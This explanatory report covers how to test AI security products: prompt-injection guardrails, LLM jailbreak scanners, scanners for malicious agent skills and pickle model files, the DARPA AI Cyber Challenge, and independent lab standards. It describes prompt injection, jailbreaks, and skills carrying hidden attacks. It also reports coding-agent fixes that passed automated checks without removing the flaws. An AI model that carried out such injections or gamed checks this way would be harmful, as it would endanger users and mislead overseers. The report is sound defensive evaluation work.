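If the bank has picked a guardrail with a good public score, it should first test it on documents that its own customers have sent. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports that its guardrail had a precision of 73% and a detection rate of 69% on a small set of deliberately difficult, hand-written examples, and warns that these figures don't predict performance on real traffic. Artificial requests can also miss parts of an application, as *BACGUARD*'s developers found when they used a real web browser instead.

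The bank's staff would have to label the documents carefully. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), who work for Cisco, explain in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* that labelling errors must be rarer than the false positives a company is willing to accept. If 1% of the documents labelled harmless actually contain attacks, the bank can't reliably measure a false positive rate of 0.2%. The bank also needs an end-to-end test, with injections planted in sample documents and a copy of the assistant connected to dummy accounts. This needn't be expensive. Wang and colleagues spent about $152 on computing to create their attacks and test every defence, though a bank would also have to pay its own staff.

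Next, the bank can run the guardrail on live traffic in "shadow mode", where it records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. Staff then review those decisions. Uber uses this stage to find legitimate requests that its rules don't yet cover. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a tool that checks an AI agent's output for fabricated content. On its first day in shadow mode, the tool wrongly flagged star ratings because they were repetitive, a mistake that would have recurred every day. Its earlier test had included only four harmless cases, none of which revealed the problem. After a repair, the tool ran for 26 days without raising any alarms. This suggests that it produces few false positives, but doesn't show whether it would catch a real fabrication.

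Shadow mode also gives the bank the numbers it needs to choose a threshold. Suppose the bank receives 100,000 harmless documents a month and 20 that contain injections.

| Threshold | Injections caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 14 | 200 |
| Looser | 18 | 1,000 |

The looser threshold catches four more injections and raises 800 more false alarms, or 200 for each extra injection. If it costs £5 to review a false alarm, each extra injection caught costs £1,000. But some of these injections would have failed anyway. If one in four succeeds in the end-to-end test, the looser threshold is worth it only when a successful attack costs the bank more than £4,000. Including the cost of delaying genuine customers would raise that figure.

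Blocking can then begin with a small share of customers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends releasing changes to 5–10% of traffic, watching the results for 24 to 48 hours, and reversing the change if they get worse. Two days is probably too short for the bank, since many payslips arrive only once a month. Cisco takes several days to several weeks to release a new detection model. It runs the old version alongside the new one, moves customers over gradually, and can move them back at once if something goes wrong.

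Published error rates from live guardrails are hard to find. Swanda and colleagues describe Cisco's procedure in detail but give no error rates from production. Pal and colleagues report that Uber's guardrail wrongly blocks and wrongly allows very few messages in production. Wrongly blocked messages are fairly easy to count because customers complain and staff can review them. Missed attacks are harder to count because a company won't notice them unless it examines messages that the guardrail allowed. Cisco's reviewers look at detections and near misses, but the bank should add a random sample of everything else, since a detector can be wrong even when its confidence score is high.

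Uber's figures also show how much results on a benchmark can differ from those on a company's own traffic. Its chosen model wrongly blocked at most 1% of harmless requests in the sets representing Uber's traffic. On a benchmark that Pal and colleagues built around AgentDojo's four applications, the best version of the guardrail wrongly blocked 3.6%. Adding a list of forbidden requests to its list of permitted ones raised that rate to 8.2% and made the guardrail less accurate overall.

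The bank will have to repeat its tests whenever the guardrail, the assistant's model or the assistant's tools change. Swanda and colleagues warn that a retrained detector may start blocking things it used to allow. Progent's poor results on AgentDyn suggest that adding tools can break a working defence. Even small changes to the assistant's instructions can matter. In the experiments in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, such changes improved some measures and worsened others. If the guardrail runs on its vendor's servers, the bank should ask whether it can keep using the version it has tested until it has tested the next one.

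## Testing scanners and security tools that run on AI

A guardrail gives a verdict on each message, so a tester can label the messages in advance and count its mistakes. A scanner searches a whole system and lists the weaknesses it finds. Nobody knows how many weaknesses a real system has, so testers can't calculate what share of them a scanner found. They therefore need a system whose weaknesses they already know, usually because they planted them.

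A scanner's detection rate is the share of known weaknesses it finds, and its precision is the share of its reports that are right. Testers also need to measure coverage, which is how much of the system the scanner examined, because otherwise a scanner that skipped half the files could appear to have found them clean. *DITTO* (2026), a comparison of scanners for AI model files, reports coverage as well as error rates.

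A scanner can also examine a system thoroughly for one kind of weakness and ignore the rest. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a tool that tricks an AI office assistant into emailing out confidential information. The tool's results don't fully reflect the risk that the same assistant will destroy a company's systems while working for an honest user.

### A planted-fault test, step by step

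In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) ran a small planted-fault test on his own scanner. He built four imitation chatbots. One had no defences, one only refused known attack phrases, and one only capped the rate of requests, for example at five a second. The fourth combined both of these defences with a login for its list of tools and a filter for passwords and personal data.

Maiorano then settled on 17 probes, or test attacks, and recorded what each should achieve against each chatbot. He did this before the first run, so he couldn't adjust the expected results to suit the scanner. He ran the scanner ten times against each chatbot and compared its findings with the expected results.

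The scanner reported 40 findings on the undefended chatbot from only 17 probes because it sends the same probe to several addresses and counts each success separately. Comparing raw totals would favor scanners that report the same fault repeatedly, so duplicate reports have to count as one.

The scanner found nine of the 12 weaknesses and reported no false ones, for a detection rate of 75% and a precision of 100%. All three misses were on the chatbot whose only defense was a limit on requests. It had no filter against jailbreaks, but the scanner reported no weaknesses. Maiorano attributes the misses to the request limit, which cut the scanner off, and doesn't count them as scanner errors. A security team would still get a clean report on a chatbot that anyone could jailbreak by sending requests more slowly.

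The perfect precision applies to only five categories of risk. Maiorano left out the findings from the scanner's older components, and some of those findings were false alarms. Planted-fault tests can also make precision look too low, because a scanner may find a real weakness that the tester didn't know about, so someone has to check unexpected reports before marking them wrong.

### When the judge is wrong

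A scanner that attacks a language model uses a judge to decide whether each attack worked. The judge may be a list of keywords or another language model. Suppose a scanner runs 1,000 attacks and 50 succeed. The judge correctly labels all 50 but also labels 5% of the 950 safe replies as successful attacks. These add about 48 false reports, so roughly half of the reported successes are wrong and the measured success rate is 9.75% instead of 5%.

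If the tester knows how often the judge is wrong, a standard formula can correct the total. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives it in this form:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of safe replies that it marks as safe. In the example, (0.0975 + 0.95 − 1) / (1 + 0.95 − 1) gives 0.05, the true rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's error rates from a small set of replies with known correct labels. The correction doesn't show which reports are false, so the security team still has to read them all.

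A judge can also miss failures. If it recognised only one in five, it would report ten of the 50. If it reported none, the formula would be useless. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that when a judge reports a failure rate of zero, that figure gives no information about the true rate unless people have checked some of the replies.

A scanner is more likely to report a false success if it keeps trying until the judge labels a reply a success. If the judge mislabels 5% of safe replies and its errors are independent, 20 failed attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one false success. In one comparison from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack that appeared strongest became the weakest after a correction for the judge's precision. The paper recommends collecting several apparent successes for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

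In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) used NVIDIA's scanner garak to run 25 categories of attack against three models. They then had a second judge, the language model Grok-4.1, mark the same replies as garak's own judge. The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the categories. In the Misleading category they disagreed on 97%, which suggests that they used different definitions of success.

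A third model, GPT-5.2, then reviewed the 22 disputed categories. Garak's own judges, which mostly match keywords and patterns, matched its verdicts 72% of the time, compared with 89% for Grok-4.1. GPT-5.2 itself matched a human's verdict on 93% of 200 replies. Garak's judges did better than Grok-4.1 in four categories, so replacing all of them would be a mistake. Replacing only the judges where a switch would improve accuracy most raised overall accuracy to 88.6% and added $1.66 to the cost of a scan, compared with $5.25 for replacing them all.

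### Garak, PyRIT and promptfoo

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) ran four scanners against the same models and labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand to check the judges. They work for Fujitsu, as do Erez and colleagues. The results below are for jailbreaks against GPT-4o.

| Scanner | Developer | Prompts | Reported attack success | Margin of error from the judge |
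|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | 802 | 55.0% | 16.8% |
| CyberSecEval | Meta | 251 | 48.6% | 14.3% |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | 310 | 9.0% | 8.9% |
| Giskard | Giskard | 90 | 7.8% | 3.1% |

A company using garak would have concluded that GPT-4o was easy to jailbreak, while one using Giskard would have thought it fairly safe. The judges' errors are too small to explain the whole gap, so much of it must come from the attacks. Garak's fixed library of published jailbreaks worked much better than the prompts that PyRIT and Giskard generated, but PyRIT's and Giskard's judges were more reliable than garak's.

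These figures don't show which scanner finds the largest share of a system's weaknesses, because Brokman and colleagues didn't plant any. They also tested versions from late 2024, and all four tools may have changed since.

Brokman and colleagues described promptfoo, another open-source tool, but didn't test it. Promptfoo's own comparison with garak mainly covers features. According to that comparison, promptfoo writes attacks to suit a particular application, while garak relies on known ones. Tailored attacks could help the bank, whose assistant has tools and permissions that a general attack library doesn't cover, but only a test with planted faults would show whether they do.

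### Scanners for agent add-ons

Some scanners examine files before anyone uses them. One kind checks "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that give an agent new abilities. A malicious skill can hide its attack in the code, the instructions, or a combination of the two.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, planted attacks in copies of genuine skills. A language model adapted each attack from a collection of real malware or prompt injections. A coding agent then used the skill in a sealed environment that recorded its files, programs and network connections. Guo and colleagues kept a skill only if they could confirm the intended behaviour, and allowed up to three rewrites. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. Prompt injections often leave no trace in such records, so a language model judged most of them. It accepted a skill even if the agent had noticed the attack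 and refused.

They added 703 malicious skills from public marketplaces, 27 from scanners' own test suites, and 4,000 popular skills that they treated as harmless. The last column below covers only the marketplace skills.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Marketplace malicious skills caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 92–96% |
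| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 98.2% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 74.0% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 77.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 87.9% |

Sentry's last figure is a range because it had to be calculated from results on separate types of attack. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines, scores poorly on the full benchmark but well on the marketplace skills, most of which came from two accounts and delivered malware in the same way. It caught 99.3% of the malware deliveries but only 9.1% of the skills that stole passwords or keys. The marketplace figures are therefore a fair guide to how well a scanner would stop last year's campaigns, but a poor guide to how well it would stop attackers who use other methods.

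The scanners that catch the most malicious skills would also be tiring to use because of their false alarms. Guo and colleagues cite Snyk's finding of 76 malicious skills among 3,984, or about 2%. At that rate, only about one in 13 of Sentry's alarms would be correct. The harmless skills in the test had passed the marketplace's own security checks, which may make any scanner that works in a similar way look better than it is.

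Guardrails were poor substitutes for skill scanners. Attention Tracker flagged every skill in the benchmark, and Llama Guard 3 caught only 12.9% of the malicious ones.

The same scanner can get very different results on different benchmarks. Three benchmarks tested Cisco's scanner in a local or rule-based mode. It caught 6.5% of malicious skills and flagged 0.4% of harmless ones in *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), compared with 35.6% and 9.6% in Guo and colleagues' benchmark and 91% and 55% in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026). The benchmarks used different skills and different rules for turning alerts into verdicts. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, harmless and malicious skills both set off a median of one alert, so counting alerts could hardly separate them.

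Adding a language model to Cisco's scanner also changed the results. GPT-5.4-mini raised the detection rate from 35.6% to 92.7% in Guo and colleagues' test. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, the much smaller Qwen3-8B lowered it from 91% to 85% and increased false alarms. A score for the scanner therefore means little without the name of the model it used.

Scanners often disagree in real marketplaces too. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners' verdicts on 61,990 skills and found disagreement on 23,702 of them, or 38%. One scanner, based on a language model, labelled 22,862 skills "suspicious" and only one "malicious". That scanner's score would depend on whether "suspicious" counts as a detection.

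### Scanners for model files

Many AI models come in the pickle format, which can run code as soon as someone opens the file. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) compared scanners on 84 malicious and 252 harmless files that an earlier project, *PickleBall* (2025), had assembled.

| Scanner | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Harmless files flagged, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 |
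| ModelScan | 75 | 16 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 |

ModelScan and PickleScan search a file for suspicious commands. ModelScan's 16 false alarms came from a command that ordinary models also use. ModelShield, which the paper introduces, monitors what a file does when it runs. It raised no false alarms but missed 37 malicious files. Two of those relied on another file that was missing from the collection, so their attacks couldn't run during the test. Another file that every scanner missed was mislabeled. Checking that each planted attack works, as Guo and colleagues did, would expose such problems before scoring.

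### Investigating alerts

Other tools use AI to do the work of a security analyst. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) tests two parts of that job with multiple-choice questions. In one, the model reads a record of what malware did in a sealed test environment and explains the malware's behaviour. In the other, it answers questions about reports on attackers and their methods. A language model helped write the malware questions, and people checked them.

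The benchmark's questions can have several correct options. According to *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), it gives one score for exact matches and another for partial ones. The partial score divides the number of correct options chosen by the number of options that are either correct or chosen. If A and C are correct and the model picks A, C and D, it gets zero for an exact match and two-thirds for a partial one. The paper reports no malware results for its own models because the records were far longer than the texts they had trained on. An analyst's tool with the same limit would perform poorly on these records.

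Multiple-choice questions give the model the evidence and a list of possible answers, whereas an analyst has to find both. In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) give an agent a database of 57 log tables from a Microsoft cloud environment that they controlled. They linked related evidence in graphs, then had a language model write 7,542 questions, each from a pair of points. One point supplies the background and the other is the answer, so the agent has to search the logs for the connection. This is closer to an investigation, but the graphs start from evidence that expert-written detection rules had already flagged, so the benchmark is a weaker test of whether an agent would notice an attack that those rules missed.

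Neither design alone shows how a finished product will perform, because performance also depends on which logs the model receives, how long it can search and when a person takes over.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested complete products. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. They examined 48 scored software projects containing 63 known flaws, most of them planted. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results.

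A system earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a working fix. It could also earn points for judging other tools' warnings and for grouping evidence about the same flaw, but lost points for grouping it wrongly. Late answers earned less, and inaccuracy lowered a system's score.

| Team | Points for triggering flaws | Points for fixes | Accuracy penalty | Final score |
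|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | −0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | −0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | −16.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | −13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | −0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | −0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | −1.1 | 9.6 |

The final ranking is a poor measure of which system was best at finding flaws. 42-b3yond-6ug came second at triggering them but sixth overall, because it lost most of its points for fixes to a bug in its submission software. Theori would have come second without its penalty. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped making progress partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to reliability.

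They also ran simpler tools on the same flaws, which gives a better measure of what AI added than the final scores do. Fuzzing, a conventional method that runs a program on many altered inputs, found 34 of the 63 flaws without a language model. Six of the seven systems each found 7 to 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed, an advantage that Zhang and colleagues attribute largely to language models.

Automatic scoring of fixes was unreliable. In these extra experiments, Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, produced 53 fixes that passed every automatic check, but experts rejected 20 of them. Some of the rejected fixes stopped the program from crashing without removing the flaw.

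Newer benchmarks can give credit for flaws that nobody planted. *MobileCybench* (2026) tests agents on 13 Android apps with 495 automatic checks. Each check looks for a broken security rule, so it can confirm a flaw that was unknown when the check was written. The best agent, OpenCode running GPT-5.6-Sol, broke a rule in 53.8% of the apps when it posed as a malicious app on the victim's phone, and in 16.7% when it attacked remotely from an ordinary account. In both cases it had only an obfuscated copy of the app. Building and running the benchmark also uncovered 23 previously unreported flaws.

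*MobileCybench* ran three models in OpenCode, so differences among them can reasonably be attributed to the models. It ran two Claude models only in Claude Code, so a gap between one of those and GPT-5.6-Sol could come from the model or from the software around it. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) has the same problem in comparing two versions of PentestGPT, a tool that imitates attackers. The older version used Kimi K2.5 and a human operator, while the newer one ran on Claude Opus 4.8 without an operator. The paper therefore reports the change in performance without attributing it to a cause. Running both models in both versions would separate the effect of the model from that of the tool.

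The choice of metric can also determine which tool ranks first. *RealVuln* (2026) compares 15 scanners on the same flawed code and ranks them by a score that gives finding flaws nine times the weight of avoiding false reports. With equal weights, a different scanner comes first. Giving more weight to finding flaws suits a company with enough staff to check the reports. *MobileCybench* warns that agents now report flaws faster than software maintainers can review them.

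### Accrediting the provider

Many companies hire a firm to attack their systems, a service called penetration testing, instead of running a tool themselves. The firm may change its AI tools every few months, faster than anyone could benchmark each version. CREST, an industry body for security firms, assesses the firms rather than their tools. On 28 July 2026 it added an optional module on AI to its existing accreditation for penetration testers, as Poireault (2026) reports in *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*.

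Independent assessors check how a firm governs its use of AI, and clients can complain to CREST about an accredited firm. No firm held the accreditation at launch, though CREST expected the first within a month. The module followed a voluntary charter, which Poireault's *New AI Security Charter Backed by Over 70 Cyber Firms* describes. Signatories promise to tell clients when they use AI, keep records that others can review, leave final oversight with qualified staff, and disclose whether they will train models on clients' data.

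These commitments would matter to the bank, because a tester could see its customers' records. But a well-governed firm may still use a scanner that misses half the weaknesses. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* is more useful for judging the quality of the testing, because it helps buyers tell realistic testing from a packaged set of jailbreaks. It covers both simple chatbots and agents that call tools. The bank could also plant a few faults in a copy of its assistant, such as a permission that lets one customer look up another's account, and see how many the firm reports.

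## Independent laboratory tests of commercial products

Comparing a dozen commercial guardrails is more work than the bank could reasonably do alone, and vendors' own comparisons conflict. An independent laboratory can run the comparison once for all buyers. It gets each product from the vendor or buys it, and records the version and settings. It also discloses who paid for the test and shows vendors their results before publication so they can point out mistakes.

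A laboratory that followed the industry's usual rules would probably have asked Amazon whether a wrong setting was the reason its Bedrock Guardrails caught only 5.7% of attacks in GuardionAI's test. But a laboratory can follow those rules and still use weak attacks.

### What AMTSO confirms

The usual rules for these tests come from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a non-profit whose members include security vendors and the laboratories that test their products. AMTSO had more than 60 member companies in 2022. It adopted general principles for testing in 2008, and its members backed its first formal standards in 2017. Jacob (2017), in *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards*, links those standards to "several recent controversies" over published tests.

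Version 1.2 of AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) requires a laboratory to notify vendors at least five business days before a test begins. The laboratory must also give them a plan that covers the products, settings, source of the attacks and scoring. A vendor can ask the laboratory to leave its product out, but the laboratory doesn't have to agree. Laboratories now follow version 1.3, which may differ in detail.

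A vendor can become a "participant" at no extra charge. It must disclose conflicts of interest and any unusual differences between the product tested and the one its customers receive. In return, it can check how the laboratory has configured its product and publish comments on the product's results. After the test, the laboratory publishes its method, the product versions, its funding and any conflicts of interest, and AMTSO decides whether the test complied.

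Compliance means that the laboratory followed this procedure. The standard states that compliance is no assurance that the results are accurate. AMTSO relies partly on a signed statement from the laboratory, aims to finish its check within two business days of the end of the test, and is not required to rerun any attacks. A test made up of 50 old jailbreaks could probably comply if the laboratory described them honestly.

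AMTSO wrote its standard for antivirus products. A laboratory can run a suspicious file in isolation to see whether it steals or destroys anything, but it has no such check for a prompt whose classification is disputable. The standard requires the laboratory to explain how it checks and classifies its samples. When the products tested are guardrails, buyers should read that explanation before they look for the compliance mark.

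Few vendors choose participant status. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab Cloud Web Application Firewall V4.0 Test Q1 2025* (2025) lists 15 vendors, of which only Imperva was a participant, and leaves four products unnamed. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) describes another laboratory's antivirus test, in which two of eight vendors were participants. A compliance report from AMTSO (2025) on a SecureIQLab web firewall test records that six vendors were asked to comment and only Imperva replied, about the scoring. The other five may have accepted their results or may not have thought the test worth disputing.

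Laboratories sometimes call a test "compliant" before AMTSO has confirmed that it is. SecureIQLab (2026) described its test of AI security products as "AMTSO-compliant" on 25 March 2026, a week before the test began, although AMTSO confirms compliance only after a test is complete. In the test plan, SecureIQLab claims only that it designed the test to comply. That wording comes from a template, and AMTSO (2017) warns that using the template doesn't guarantee approval.

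### SecureIQLab's plan for AI firewalls

SecureIQLab's plan has 24 attack scenarios and eight scenarios made up of harmless requests.

| Part of the test | Scenarios | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 8 | Direct and indirect injection, payment card numbers in prompts, floods of requests |
| Output | 13 | Leaks of another user's data, dangerous commands in replies, invented citations |
| Retrieval | 3 | Stored documents with hidden instructions or false information |
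| Harmless requests | 8 | Security training material, 16-digit numbers that aren't payment cards, long contracts |

The harmless scenarios are one of the plan's strengths. Like the prompts in NotInject, they resemble attacks, and several match what the bank's customers would send. But the plan doesn't give the number of prompts in each scenario, so buyers can't tell how precise the scores will be. Some output scenarios also depend on the application around the guardrail. One checks whether the application makes web code in a model's reply harmless before displaying it, which is normally the application developer's job.

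SecureIQLab considered 18 products, including Lakera (now listed under Check Point), HiddenLayer's platform, Google's Model Armor and F5's guardrail. The list does not include Amazon's and Microsoft's guardrails, so the test can't resolve vendors' disagreement over how well those two work.

The laboratory planned to turn on every generally available protection within the test's scope, use the vendor's recommended default settings, and do no further tuning. This limits a vendor's chance to tune its product for the test and resembles what many customers do. But default thresholds differ, so a product from a vendor that is cautious about blocking may look weaker than one that blocks more readily.

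It is also unclear how far the attacks will adapt. The plan describes predefined test cases, run by automated scripts and supplemented by human attackers. However, SecureIQLab (2026) says the AI agents on its SOCx platform learn from each engagement. If the agents learn during this test, products tested later could face a more experienced attacker than earlier ones. The laboratory could prevent this by resetting the agents before testing each product, or at least publish the order of testing and the number of attempts.

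The schedule called for testing to start on 18 May, disputes to open on 22 June and results to be published on 20 July. Vendors would have two weeks to challenge their results. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) lists the same publication date, but SecureIQLab does not appear to have released the results as of early December 2026. The plan allows delays while vendors fix flaws or until they are available for testing, so a delay doesn't necessarily mean that the test failed.

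Vendors can also ask to withdraw. SecureIQLab will consider a request only if the product is outside the test's scope, it isn't yet on general release, or publishing the results would not serve the public interest. The last ground is a weak point because the laboratory alone decides what it covers. Vendors can apply until the end of the dispute phase, by which time they know their scores. If a vendor withdraws at that stage, the report will list its product as "Tested, not published", so readers will at least know that a result is missing.

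### Should blocking without logging score 75%?

SecureIQLab gives a product full marks for an attack that it both blocks and logs, 75% for one it only blocks, 25% for one it only logs, and nothing for one it neither blocks nor logs. This is the same as giving 75 points for blocking and 25 for logging:

score = 0.75 × share of attacks blocked + 0.25 × share of attacks logged

The table applies the formula to five imaginary products, assuming that every attack counts equally.

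| Product | Attacks blocked | Attacks logged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: blocks everything, logs nothing | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| B: blocks and logs 90%, misses the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| C: blocks and logs 75%, misses the rest | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| D: logs everything, blocks two-thirds | 67% | 100% | 75% |
| E: logs everything, blocks nothing | 0% | 100% | 25% |

Product A stops every attack but scores 15 points lower than Product B, which lets one in ten through unnoticed. SecureIQLab justifies this scoring by arguing that when a product blocks an attack without reporting it, the security team cannot investigate the attack, connect it with other activity or show an auditor what happened.

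Repeated attacks make the argument stronger. Product A's perfect record covers only the attacks in the test, and a real attacker can keep trying new ones. If the bank suspends an account after five logged attempts, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 5% chance of getting through, compared with 63% over 100 unnoticed attempts. The log reduces the risk this way only if a person or program acts on it.

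The argument against the rule is that a successful attack can do harm that logs can't undo. If the bank's assistant can send money, 100 attacks like those in the test would lead to ten fraudulent payments with B and none with A. B is the better product only if its records of the 90 blocked attacks are worth more to the bank than the ten payments. The bank may also be able to fix A's weakness easily, because an application can usually detect that a guardrail has refused a message and write its own log entry, though perhaps without the reason for the refusal. The application can't do this for attacks that B missed.

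The rule undervalues blocking for an assistant that can move money. It is more reasonable for a chatbot that only answers questions, where one successful attack does little damage and a pattern of attempts is useful to know about. No single weighting suits both, so the laboratory should publish the share of attacks blocked and the share logged as separate figures. A, C and D all have a combined score of 75%, even though they would fail in different ways.

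The rule distinguishes between blocking and logging, unlike Raucle's leaderboard, where E would score 100%. But the rule covers only attacks. The plan doesn't specify how false alarms affect the score, and it includes risk weighting but doesn't list the weights. If all 32 scenarios counted equally and a false alarm scored zero, a product that blocked and logged every message, harmless or not, would still score 75%.

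### Scores close to 100%

In August 2026, SecureIQLab published some AI results from another test, which covered twelve cloud services that filter traffic to websites and to the interfaces through which programs exchange data. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab Cloud Web Application and API Protection CyberRisk Methodology v5.0* (2026) names the vendors, which include Amazon, Microsoft, Cloudflare and F5. The scores are for these companies' web protection services and may not reflect the guardrails that some of them sell separately.

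SecureIQLab's *Cloud WAAP Solutions Near Ceiling on Legacy Attacks* reports that each of twelve services faced 1,608 attacks and 1,487 harmless requests. Scores for stopping prompt injection ranged from 35% to 100%, and nine services scored 100%. The average score for catching unsafe model output was 99.4%. Scores for operational readiness in AI security, which covers deployment and governance, ranged from 0% to 100%.

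None of these AI results counted towards the main security score or the overall operational score. A service could therefore earn the top rank, "Leader", while stopping only 35% of prompt injections. The bank would have to look up the prompt injection score separately.

F5 (2026) reports that its AI Guardrails product blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attacks (98.36%) in an even larger test by SecureIQLab. It blocked 99.33% of prompt injections. In a second SecureIQLab test, the same guardrail combined with F5's web protection service blocked 95% of prompt injections. The two tests used different attacks and setups, so even one laboratory's results for one guardrail can vary by several percentage points.

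F5's 98.36% is the share of attacks blocked, so it isn't comparable with a score under SecureIQLab's plan for AI firewalls. The plan's formula also counts logging, so the same block rate would score between 73.8%, if the product logged no attacks, and 98.8%, if it logged all of them.

F5 gives no false positive rate with the 98.36%, and a product that refused every message would have scored 100%. The sample is large enough that chance alone would move the score by only about 0.2 percentage points either way, but that precision is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know how many customers the guardrail would block. The uncertainty is also larger if many of the attacks were variations on the same few ideas.

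The web protection test did measure false alarms. Four services raised none on 1,452 ordinary requests, the median was nine, and the worst service flagged 275, or 18.9%. The AI part of the test included only 35 harmless requests, so even a service that flagged none of them could have an actual false positive rate of about 8% on such requests.

Another possible reason for very high scores is that the attacks were too easy. F5's web protection service stopped only 19% of attacks on language models before F5 added its guardrail, compared with 97% afterwards, so the attacks were not trivial for ordinary web filters. But they may have been easy for any product designed to detect known injections, as the static attacks in Ma and colleagues' test were for PIGuard.

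Perfect scores also make it impossible to rank the products that get them, even though their true miss rates may differ. Telling the nine tied services apart would require harder attacks, many more attacks, or both.

SecureIQLab's test of cloud firewalls shows that harder attacks can reveal large differences between products. The twelve firewalls received security scores from 36.3% to 98.5% and averaged only 48.7% against advanced techniques for evading detection (SecureIQLab, 2026). These firewalls protect ordinary networks, so the results don't indicate how well guardrails would perform, but they do show that the laboratory is able and willing to publish low scores.

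### Fitting the test to the product

NSS Labs, another testing laboratory, published a method for testing AI security products in April 2026. The method covers eight areas, including prompt injection, data theft, agents' use of tools, record-keeping and speed. NSS Labs (2026) plans to run hundreds of thousands of attack variations without giving vendors full details in advance. It tests each product on the features the vendor publicly documented, and does not aim to declare a single winner.

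Testing only the features a product documents is fair to specialised products. A guardrail that only screens prompts shouldn't fail because it doesn't control an agent's tools, and a company may buy another product for that. But a vendor could avoid a bad result by not documenting a weak feature. Averages would also be misleading. Suppose one product documents five features and scores 95% on each, while another scores 95% on the same five and 60% on three more. The second product's average is only about 82%, although it matches the first on the five shared features and offers three that the first doesn't document.

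NSS Labs can avoid this by publishing a separate result for each feature and marking missing features as unsupported. The bank could then rule out any product that has no result for indirect injection, regardless of its average score. The laboratory also has to decide which tests a vague claim covers, because a vendor might describe an "AI firewall" in its documentation without saying whether it scans uploaded files.

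SecureIQLab's method lists 32 scenarios, but some parts of the test are optional. Vendors must declare beforehand which of these they will join, and the final report will disclose which they skipped. Buyers should therefore check what each product was tested on before comparing total scores in either laboratory's results.

SecureIQLab tests how a product performs with its default settings, while NSS Labs' method is better suited to checking whether a product works as documented. SecureIQLab's results would probably be more useful to a buyer with no staff to tune a guardrail, and NSS Labs' results could be more useful to a bank assembling several tools.

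### Who pays and who decides what to publish

SecureIQLab is funding its own test of AI firewalls and says vendors have no influence on the method or results. It also plans to sell vendors the right to use those results in marketing. After its cloud firewall test, SecureIQLab (2026) offered vendors reprints of its report and licences to display its badges. A vendor is more likely to pay for these if its product did well, so the laboratory has a financial reason to prefer tests in which many products succeed. The firewall scores as low as 36.3% are evidence that this incentive doesn't always determine the results.

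SecureIQLab's *Bridging the Security Intelligence Gap* lists four badge ranks, Leader, Contender, Visionary and Upcomer, none of which sounds like a failure. Vendors then publicize the most flattering details. Palo Alto Networks' *SecureIQLab Report* says that the company "dominates testing" and is one of "only eight vendors" to pass the firewall test's resiliency evaluation. Twelve vendors took part, so two-thirds of them passed.

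SecureIQLab also works for the companies it tests. Its *Security Vendor Services* offers custom tests for "brand development" and invites vendors to help refine the laboratory's methods, whether or not it is testing their products. Vendors know their products well and can spot mistakes in a test, but they can also argue for including attacks that their products already stop. The laboratory could reduce suspicion of bias by publishing vendors' suggestions and noting which ones it adopted.

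NSS Labs has similar ties to vendors. It wrote two papers on AI security, including a list of questions for buyers to ask, with help from Amazon, F5 and Microsoft, which all sell guardrails (NSS Labs, 2026). This doesn't show that the companies shaped the test method NSS Labs released a month later, but their involvement matters to buyers because NSS Labs may test their products.

On its page about the results, F5 says that it "engaged" SecureIQLab but had no part in designing or running the test. That addresses the concern that F5 influenced the score, but not the risk of selective publication. If ten vendors commissioned private tests and only the three with scores above 98% published them, the published scores could all be accurate and still give readers a false picture of the market. F5 does not say whether it committed to publishing the result before it knew the score.

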